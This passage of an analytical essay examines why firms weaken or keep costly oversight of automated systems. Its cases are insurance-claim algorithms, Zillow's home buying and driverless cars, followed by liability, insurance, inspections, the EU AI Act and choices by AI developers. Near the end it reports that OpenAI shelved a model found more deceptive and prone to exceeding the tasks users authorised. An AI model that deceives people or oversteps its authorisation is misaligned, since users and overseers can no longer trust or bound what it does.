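Before PxDx, the high cost of review had protected patients. Former executives said that a nurse and a doctor could spend a few hundred dollars' worth of time on a denial, so for cheap tests Cigna found it simpler to pay. Suppose that a denial saves the insurer an amount b, that the insurer ends up paying a share a of denied claims after appeals, and that each denial costs d to process. Denying claims is profitable if

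b·(1 − a) > d

In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It estimated that the change would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, which makes b about $135 per denial. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so even if every appeal succeeded, a denial would still save about $128 on average. That is too little to justify a $200 review but far more than the cost of a click. Cigna added the test, although it had warned of "a negative customer experience" in its own presentation.

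Some of these denials were probably right. Muney said the list was meant to stop tests that patients didn't need or that might harm them, and lower spending can keep premiums down. Nobody outside Cigna knows how many of the 300,000 were wrong. One patient, a doctor, appealed twice over a $350 vitamin D test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it justified, and Cigna then paid.

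Appeals are a poor way to measure the error rate. ProPublica reported that when a congressional committee began looking into PxDx in May 2023, its chair noted that patients in Cigna's Medicare plans appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval, and that about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned. Those plans and decisions were different from the ones involving PxDx, and patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

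Cigna called the original report "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them, and that no patient lost care, since the decision came after treatment. The last point is true, but the patient still received the bill. In court, Cigna called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

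### Targets for nursing-home stays at UnitedHealth

Staff at UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, had more time for each patient, but a performance target reportedly limited how they could use it. The dispute concerns Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance programme for people over 65. In 2020, UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, which manages patients' care after they leave hospital. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, predicts how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home by comparing them with records of 6 million others.

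A case manager, often a trained therapist, gathers the patient's records and recommends more care or an end to payment. A naviHealth doctor makes the final decision. Casey Ross and Bob Herman described this process in a 2023 series for the health news outlet STAT, reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. Internal documents showed that case managers' 2022 goal was to keep stays within 3% of the days nH Predict projected. naviHealth tightened the goal to less than 1% for 2023.

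The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. If the software allotted ten patients 100 days between them, they could stay for 101. Three former case managers told Ross and Herman that supervisors tracked this target closely and that missing it could lead to discipline. One of them, Amber Lynch, said naviHealth had fired her for missing performance goals, including this target and paperwork deadlines.

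A limit of 1% is very tight for one person's caseload, even if the software is right on average. Suppose a case manager has 100 patients in a year, with a prediction of 17 days each. Their real needs vary around that figure with a standard deviation of five days, so about two-thirds of them need between 12 and 22 days. The total then varies by about 50 days from year to year (5 × √100). A case manager who gave every patient exactly the right amount of care would still miss the target fairly often:

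| Target | Days allowed above the predicted 1,700 | Chance of missing it by bad luck |
|---|---|---|
| Within 3% | 51 | 15% |
| Within 1% | 17 | 37% |

To be 95% sure of meeting the 1% target, the case manager would have to cut about 65 days from the total. That averages less than a day per patient, but the easiest days to cut are those of the patients who stay longest, who are often the sickest.

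Luck matters much less across a whole company, because long and short stays cancel out. A naviHealth spokesperson said that the 1% target was based on company-wide data, that it was one of several performance measures, and that supervisors did not apply it to an individual patient's care. But the documents listed the target among an individual case manager's goals. UnitedHealth said that naviHealth did not use the tool to deny care or give staff incentives to do so, and that medical directors made adverse decisions under Medicare's rules.

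Patients or their families paid if the predicted stay was too short. In 2020, before these targets, nH Predict predicted a 15-day nursing home stay for Dolores Millam after surgery on a broken leg, though her doctor had told her to stay off the leg for at least six weeks. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, stopped paying a few days after the predicted date. She stayed nearly three months and received a bill for almost $40,000 before a judge ruled that her treatment should be paid for in full.

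*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found a broader rise in refusals. UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage plans ‘intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits’*.

That increase can't all be attributed to nH Predict. The requests covered several kinds of facility, and UnitedHealth has given a court evidence that naviHealth doesn't use the tool for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals. UnitedHealthcare was also automating other parts of its reviews. In July 2026, after new reports from the health department's inspector general, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to the company again and noted that large insurers had since claimed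 to be reducing the burden of advance approval.

### What the courts have decided

Neither insurer's case has gone to trial. The most important ruling on PxDx is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it kept this promise because its doctors used PxDx. The judge held that the promise did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and added that doctors who allegedly spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not oversee the algorithm.

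At that stage of a case, a judge must assume that the patients' allegations are true. The ruling therefore means that doing what the patients describe would break the promise, but it leaves open whether Cigna did it. The judge also dismissed the PxDx claims of three of the six patients, because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not reviewed their bills and the patients offered none in reply.

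The lawsuit against UnitedHealth depends on a similar promise, that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The plaintiffs' *Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company used the 1% target to limit employees' discretion to depart from the prediction. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that the lawsuit "has no merit". A judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract continue.

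In its March *Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool's purpose, the savings the company expected from buying naviHealth, and the company's internal AI review board. UnitedHealth also had to produce records on the performance, pay and discipline of staff who recommend care, but it could keep the source code private. These documents could show whether the target changed decisions, which former employees' memories alone cannot establish.

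| | PxDx | nH Predict |
|---|---|---|
| What the company says | Doctors decide, and PxDx is not an "algorithm" | Medical directors decide, and the tool is only a guide |
| What it admits | Using PxDx to determine medical necessity | Using predictions to inform families and care providers |
| What a court has ruled | A doctor's click would not satisfy the plan's promise | The contract claims can proceed |
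| What remains undecided | Whether doctors reviewed the claims properly | Whether the tool was used to decide coverage |
| Next steps | Class certification, with a trial set for November 2027 | Class certification, with the case ready for trial in about December 2027 |

Cigna (2025) made the admission about PxDx in its formal answer in court. Two patients remained in that case by August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), in which both sides asked for slightly later deadlines. The UnitedHealth dates are from Elkins (2026), *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*. Class certification will determine whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

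Some claims about the UnitedHealth case go beyond the evidence. In September 2026, social media posts presented the tool's "90% error rate" as breaking news, as Potter (2026) noted in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*. The plaintiffs base that figure on appealed denials, and they say only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If patients appealed 20 of 10,000 denials and won 18, the error rate among the other 9,980 would still be unknown.

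### Zillow pays for its own mistakes

An insurer can profit from a wrongful denial, so the insurance cases easily fit the view that firms neglect other people's losses. Zillow fits it less easily, because it had to pay for its own errors. The American property website launched Zillow Offers in 2018 to buy homes directly, make small repairs and resell them within months. An algorithm estimated each home's sale price, and pricing staff could correct the estimate.

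By early 2021, Zillow was buying far fewer houses than its main rival, Opendoor. Parker and Putzier (2021) reported in the Wall Street Journal's *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* that managers then pushed for more purchases, raised offers and kept pricing staff from overriding the algorithm. Shareholders made similar allegations in a lawsuit. Zillow's results show that purchases rose from 3,805 homes in the second quarter to 9,680 in the third, when it sold only 3,032.

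Human review and a purchase target conflict here even if the algorithm is right on average. Suppose 100 owners each have a house that Zillow could resell for $400,000 after costs. The algorithm's offers are $20,000 too high for half of the houses and $20,000 too low for the other half. Owners who know what their house is worth accept only the high offers, so Zillow buys 50 houses and loses $1 million. If analysts catch 60% of the high offers before they go out, Zillow buys 20 houses and loses $400,000. The analysts save $600,000 but also cut purchases by 60%, which makes a manager's purchase target harder to meet.

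On 2 November 2021, Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It had written down the value of its houses by $304 million in the third quarter, and the business lost $881 million before tax over the year. The closure and losses mainly hurt shareholders and the employees who lost their jobs, while many sellers had received more than their houses were worth.

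Zillow blamed its losses on the difficulty of forecasting house prices. This was probably a large part of the cause, since price growth slowed in the summer of 2021 and a shortage of builders delayed repairs. Opendoor avoided a similar loss that year but lost more than $900 million in a single quarter of 2022, after mortgage rates rose. Even careful analysts might only have reduced Zillow's losses.

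Still, if the reports are right, a firm can weaken a profitable check even when it bears nearly all the loss (s close to 1 in the inequality V + q·s·L > c). This fits the earlier argument about measured goals, because Zillow could count purchases every day but learned its profit on a house only months later. Zillow then corrected the mistake quickly, closing the business within a year of speeding up its purchases, whereas Cigna had used PxDx for more than a decade before the public heard about it.

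### Uber's fatal crash in 2018

A company that tests driverless cars also pays for a crash, but the person it hits loses far more. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, published its report in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. It found problems with every protection that might have saved her:

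| Protection | What had happened to it |
|---|---|
| A second operator in the car | Uber had moved from two operators to one in autumn 2017 |
| The Volvo's own emergency braking | Uber disabled it whenever its software was driving |
| Uber's software | It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian |
| Automatic braking by that software | Uber had built in a one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms |
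| The remaining operator | She was looking at her phone until about a second before impact |
| Video of operators at work | Uber could have reviewed it but rarely did |

This resembles the drift towards the limit of safe practice that Rasmussen described, except that Uber made several of the changes deliberately and had a reason for each. The second operator mostly recorded data, which Uber thought it could do in other ways, and the Volvo's radar could have interfered with Uber's own. Uber was also in a hurry. *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018), in the New York Times, reported that the company hoped to open a driverless taxi service by the end of the year.

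The NTSB's report includes an unusually direct test of a control that a company had switched off. Volvo simulated the crash with its emergency braking turned on, using 20 variations in how Herzberg might have moved. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in showing that its brakes worked, but the simulation is much better evidence than a comparison between companies.

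The value of a second operator is harder to estimate. The operator had been looking down for about a third of the trip. If a second person had been just as inattentive, but at independent times, both would have been looking down about a ninth of the time. Two bored people might distract or rely on each other, so the real benefit could be smaller.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. Uber had done too little to prevent this kind of inattention, which resembles the developers' approval fatigue. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

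When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car and left the Volvo's emergency braking on. It could evidently have taken both precautions before the crash. It sold the programme to a rival, Aurora, two years later.

### Cruise and its regulators

General Motors' subsidiary Cruise went further than Uber and removed the operator from its cars. In August 2023, California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Cruise wanted $1 billion in revenue by 2025 and was expanding quickly, despite complaints from the fire department that its cars got in the way of emergency crews. Within days of the approval, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state asked the company to halve its fleet in the city.

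On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as its software was designed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. A person at the wheel would probably have got out to look before moving the car.

State regulators were the remaining human check. Cruise's staff played them a video of the crash without pointing out the dragging, and connection problems kept some officials from seeing all of it. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had meant to mislead them. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and agreed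 to pay $500,000. It had already agreed to pay the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, $1.5 million.

General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. The two penalties together come to about 0.02% of that. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the penalties did, because without them it could not sell driverless rides in its main market. But General Motors said it stopped because of the time and money needed to expand and because competition was growing. The crash may only have hastened a decision the company would have made anyway.

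### Tesla removes the monitor, Waymo the driver

Tesla sells driver-assistance software to ordinary drivers, who are supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. The car checks that they do, at first by sensing pressure on the steering wheel and later also with a camera. In December 2023, after NHTSA concluded that these checks might not be enough to prevent misuse, Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars to strengthen the checks through a software update. Four months later, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the update had worked.

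Tesla has since relaxed some of the checks. It stopped requiring drivers to put regular pressure on the wheel if the camera could see that they were attentive. In December 2025, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the latest version would let drivers text in some traffic conditions, although most American states ban texting at the wheel. Constant reminders annoy customers, so V is probably negative for this control, as it was for making ChatGPT less flattering.

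Tesla's taxi service opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat of each car to intervene if necessary. In January 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers without this safety monitor in some cars and kept monitors in the others. Removing monitors gradually is a reasonable way to test a system, and every driverless service must eventually remove them. Outsiders couldn't easily judge whether Tesla had waited long enough, because the company had asked NHTSA to keep its descriptions of the taxis' early crashes confidential.

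Waymo, which began as Google's driverless car project in 2009, lost faith in human supervision much earlier. In 2013, it let employees use a system that drove on freeways while they watched. Cameras showed some of them using their phones or putting on make-up, and one fell asleep. Waymo's then chief executive told reporters this in 2017 and said the company had given up on handing control back to a person. It kept trained safety drivers in its test cars while it worked on a car that would not need them.

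Waymo then expanded slowly. It opened a fully driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020 and took another five years to offer the public freeway rides. By November 2026, it was giving more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) describes the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

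The difference is very large and covers a great many miles, but Waymo produced the analysis, and the result depends partly on which drivers are used for comparison. The analysis is less informative about deaths. American drivers kill roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have killed about three over the same distance, too few for a precise comparison.

An injury rate can also miss a dangerous fault that has not yet hurt anyone. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a section closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. By the end of the month, it had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops'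 *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Its cars continued to run on city streets.

### Comparing the four car companies

Waymo moved most cautiously and now has the largest service of the four, but caution may not be the reason, because the companies differed in many other ways. Uber's crash happened in 2018, when the technology was far less capable, and Waymo had started years before any of the others. Waymo's cars combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, while Tesla relies almost entirely on cameras. Alphabet, the parent company of Google and Waymo, could also cover more than a decade of losses. An equally cautious company with less money might have run out before it carried any passengers.

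Money does not fully explain the results either, because General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Tesla has loosened its checks on drivers and is still selling cars, which is hard to reconcile with the view that carelessness is bad for business. With only four companies, almost any single difference between them could be made to fit the results.

Changes within one company are more informative. Uber ran similar cars with one operator and with two, and with Volvo's automatic braking off and on. The simulation estimates what that braking would have done on the night of the crash. An insurer could learn as much by giving a random sample of its denied claims to doctors who had enough time, the patient's file and no target to meet. It might then find that it owes money, like the online shop that looks for wrongful refusals.

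## What makes a firm keep a control that costs it money

A firm that suspects it owes people money will rarely go looking for them unless someone outside gives it a reason. Courts, customers and regulators can do this, and each changes a different part of the rule V + q·s·L > c. In the invented example, the firm dropped a useful control because its own gain fell $0.2 million a year short of the cost. Any one of these changes would close the gap:

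| Pressure | What it changes | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | The firm's share of the loss, s | From 20% to above 40% |
| Buyers' requirements | Extra business, V | From $0.1m to above $0.3m a year |
| Cheaper controls | Yearly cost, c | From $0.5m to below $0.3m |
| Regulation | Adds an expected fine for not having the control | Above $0.2m a year, for instance a 5% chance of a fine above $4m |

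People who see controls as good engineering expect firms to keep costly ones mainly because customers want them and their costs fall. Others, who worry about competition, want pressure that also applies to every rival.

Making a control cheaper won't always persuade a firm to keep it. If a reviewer finds refunds that the shop wrongly refused, the shop has to pay them, so it loses money even if the reviewer works for free. The shop will check for such refusals only if it would otherwise lose customers or have to pay in some other way.

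### A chatbot's promise of a refund

Courts have begun to hold firms responsible for what their AI systems tell people. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had booked flights after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but it linked to a page that said they couldn't. Moffatt applied within a week, and Air Canada refused to pay.

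Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The Air Canada ruling gives firms a reason to test a chatbot against their own policies, since a firm that can show reasonable care may have a defence. But the airline relied on contract terms that it never showed the tribunal, so a better-prepared firm might have won.

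The amount is also too small to change much by itself. If a chatbot misleads 50 passengers in the same way and only one goes to a tribunal, the airline pays C$812 and keeps about C$32,000 that it would have owed the others. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation and spent 15 months on the claim, which many people would not do for C$650.

Courts disagree more about liability to people who never used the system. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes an interim injunction that a Munich court granted against Google on 28 May 2026, after its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely accused a publisher of running subscription scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements, according to *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Google said it would appeal (Reuters, *Google to challenge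 German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026). The Decoder reported that, within days, a Berlin court reached the opposite conclusion in a different context.

### Firms that cannot pay

A court can't take more from a firm than the firm has, even if it catches every fault. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this limit weakens liability. Someone with $30,000 will treat a possible $100,000 judgment as if it were for $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage, because it can lose only the $100 million.

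In the decision rule, s can therefore never exceed the firm's assets divided by L. If the utility could cause $5 billion in damage, its share is at most 2%, however good the courts are.

The problem also depends on the type of liability. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it took too little care, so a proper precaution removes its liability completely. Suppose the $0.5 million control cuts the yearly probability of a $50 million loss from 3% to 1%, and customers pay nothing extra for it. The firm's yearly saving from the control would be:

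| Firm's assets | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $10m | $0.2m, so it drops the control | $0.3m, so it drops the control |
| $20m | $0.4m, so it drops the control | $0.6m, so it keeps the control |
| $30m | $0.6m, so it keeps the control | $0.9m, so it keeps the control |

The firm with $20 million acts carefully only under a negligence rule, even though it could never pay for the whole loss. The rule has this effect only if the court can tell what care the firm took. A judge can see whether an agent had a spending limit, but will struggle to find out whether a reviewer was paying attention on a particular afternoon.

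Neither rule works for the largest harms. At $10 million per death, a disaster that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion, which no AI developer could pay. Small firms would run out of money at much lower damages, and almost any of them can now deploy an agent.

Insurance could pay victims what the firm can't. If an insurer covered the full $50 million and could verify the control, it could charge the firm $1 million a year less for having the control. The firm would then keep the control to get the discount. But the firms that most need cover have the least reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, if the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, they would spend 70% of the premium on losses they would never have had to pay.

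Insurance can also make firms less careful. Shavell found that insurance leads to proper care if insurers can observe precautions and adjust their prices, and that it tends to reduce care if they can't. An insurer can easily check that a plant has installed a safety device, but not how well it trains its operators. Shavell later found the same pattern when the law requires firms to buy cover (*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, 2005). An insurer could easily verify the online shop's $100 refund limit, but could judge its reviewers only by testing them, for instance with planted errors.

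### What insurers exclude and what they require

American insurers have responded to AI mostly by trying to exclude AI-related risks from their policies. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to do this. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's*. AIG told regulators in Illinois that it expected claims related to generative AI to increase (The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*).

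In January 2026, standard exclusions for generative AI became available for commercial general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for injury and damage. They were written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk that drafts the wording most American insurers build on. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) lists the three forms. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. The other two each remove part of that cover.

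By April, five large insurers, including Chubb and Travelers, had filed to use these forms or their own versions (Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). The insurance seller Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state-level filing records by the end of July, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 were already in force (Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). These records show where insurers are allowed to use an exclusion, but not how many policies contain one. A lawyer told Jergler that insurers were still deciding how broad to make their exclusions and which policies to put them in.

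Insurers have good reason to be nervous about AI, because one fault can cause many claims at once. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system that passes a whole defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If their faults are independent, the insurer will nearly always pay between $70 million and $130 million a year. If they all use the same AI model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion about one year in a hundred. The average is $100 million a year in both cases, but the second could bankrupt the insurer.

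An exclusion can make a wealthy firm more careful, since it must pay for its own losses. For a firm with few assets, it mostly leaves victims unpaid. An exclusion that applies to any use of AI also removes cover whether or not the firm has controls. Under the broadest ISO form, a contractor who used AI for a single cost estimate could lose cover for a later claim about that job.

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that insurers should reward good practice instead. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion for AI could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so he has an interest in insurers offering it.

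Some British insurers are writing AI cover explicitly into their policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. Fortune (2025) reported that the American start-up AIUC planned to publish a standard for AI agents, have independent auditors try to make agents fail or leak data, and charge less to insure the safer ones. An audit like this measures how well a control works, which is what Shavell's argument requires.

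### What buyers ask for

A firm can also show a certificate to its customers. If a hospital or bank refuses to buy an agent without one, the certificate is worth the profit on the whole contract to the seller. In the example, one contract with a yearly profit of $0.2 million would be enough to justify keeping the control, even if no other customer cared about the certificate.

There is little evidence that buyers will pay a supplier for safety controls. In a survey of 600 business insurance decision-makers by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% extra for AI cover (IT Brew (2025)). This shows that firms want compensation when something goes wrong, but not that they would pay a supplier to prevent it. The same article recommends controls that insurers or buyers could require, including human oversight, monitoring and limits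 on access.

Buyers mainly ask for protection against their own losses, so a shop buying a refund agent is unlikely to ask how often the agent refuses valid claims. A government buyer could ask for protections for the public, but the Pentagon adopted Grok soon after the scandal over images it generated.

### Random safety inspections

Inspectors can look for missing precautions before anyone gets hurt. The best evidence on whether this works comes from California, where the safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected firms with 409 similar firms that were eligible for inspection but not chosen.

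Random selection matters because inspectors often visit a workplace after an accident. Injuries usually fall after an unusually bad year anyway, which makes these visits look more effective than they are. The researchers also used insurance claims instead of firms' safety logs to count injuries, because inspectors often make firms keep better logs, which show more injuries.

Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards, and the cost of their injury claims fell by 26%, as Levine (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, told Congress. The improvement lasted for at least five years. Inspections had no clear effect on the businesses:

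| Outcome | Estimated effect of an inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Total payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

Based on the study, a large loss of jobs is unlikely, but the inspected firms could have lost several per cent of their sales without the researchers detecting it. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms and 5.6% of the others had closed, a difference that could be due to chance.

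Levine estimated that an inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. Only about $33,000 of this came from the direct cost of claims. The rest depends on a survey in which executives guessed that each dollar of claims caused two to five dollars of other costs, such as lost production.

The researchers chose the comparison firms themselves because they did not have the list from which the agency drew its random sample, so the study was not quite a randomised trial. The Department of Labor's review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, therefore rates the study's evidence of cause and effect as moderate.

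The same researchers later studied a federal programme that did use a lottery, with 13,251 workplaces. Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, reports that an inspection reduced serious injuries by about 4% over four years, though this narrowly missed statistical significance, and had no significant effect on business results. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), the published version, puts the reduction at 9% over five years. The smaller estimate doesn't adjust for comparison workplaces that inspectors visited later, which probably explains part of the gap. Johnson and colleagues also estimated that inspectors could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better.

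These results seem to conflict with the Oregon study, in which employers with injury claims survived longer. But that study compared firms that differed in many ways, while an inspection lottery isolates the effect of inspection. The inspection studies suggest that many employers had left out precautions they could afford. That supports the engineers' view that safety need not hurt a business, but also shows that firms don't always adopt such precautions voluntarily.

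AI regulators would have a harder job, because a wrongful refusal is much harder to spot than a missing guard on a saw.

### The EU's postponed oversight duties

The European Union's AI Act will require some of these controls by law. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or act as safety parts in machinery. Providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 14 says what the overseer must be able to do:

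- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and, where it controls the input data, ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. For most companies, the maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

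These duties require more than a signature. A doctor who had 1.2 seconds for each claim could hardly interpret the output or notice anything unexpected. But the Act sets no minimum time per decision, so much will depend on how regulators judge "effective" oversight. Its list of high-risk uses includes software that prices health insurance but doesn't mention software that private insurers use to refuse claims, and an online shop's refund agent would probably fall outside it too.

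Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The European Commission had argued that the technical standards firms need for compliance weren't ready. That concern is reasonable, because a firm that has to guess what the law requires may buy the wrong control. But the delay also gives firms another 12 to 16 months without this legal reason to pay for oversight, and those that prepared early have paid before their rivals.

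### AI developers that accepted a cost

Some AI developers have recently given up sales or capability when no law required it. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

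After the ChatGPT update of April 2025, OpenAI had promised to let faults such as deception block a launch, and this time it did. But customers don't want a deceptive agent that exceeds its instructions, so the decision also fits the view that safety is ordinary quality control. The delay was fairly short too, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

To limit misuse, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

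Moonshot had a particular reason to act before release because it published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. A company can't monitor or withdraw copies on other people's computers. Access to the weights also lets users retrain the model on the missing material. The model was still competitive after the removal. In early December, it led the open-weight models on an independent index, according to Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

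Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until its filters against misuse improve. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Misuse mostly harms people who are not customers, so the pause is a harder test of a company's motives than OpenAI's decision. However, Anthropic still sells its existing models and decides for itself when the filters are good enough.

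Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay was a real cost to the company, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. "The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" (Askell et al., 2019) had described the same problem.

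Critics saw the change as a broken promise. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it. The organisers also cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The statement appeared on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, and Amodei announced the pause 12 days later. The criticism may have influenced the announcement, but nobody has shown that it did.

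The pause doesn't replace the old commitments, because a company can pause when it can afford to, but a commitment matters most when stopping would be expensive and a rival is close behind. Anthropic now wants a legal limit that would bind its rivals too. In October, it told California's governor that officials should be able to ask courts to block the release of risky models (Rozen, 2026, *Anthropic Tells California Governor Courts Should Be Able to Block Risky AI*). Where it applied, such a rule would make caution less costly for each company because its competitors would face the same limit.
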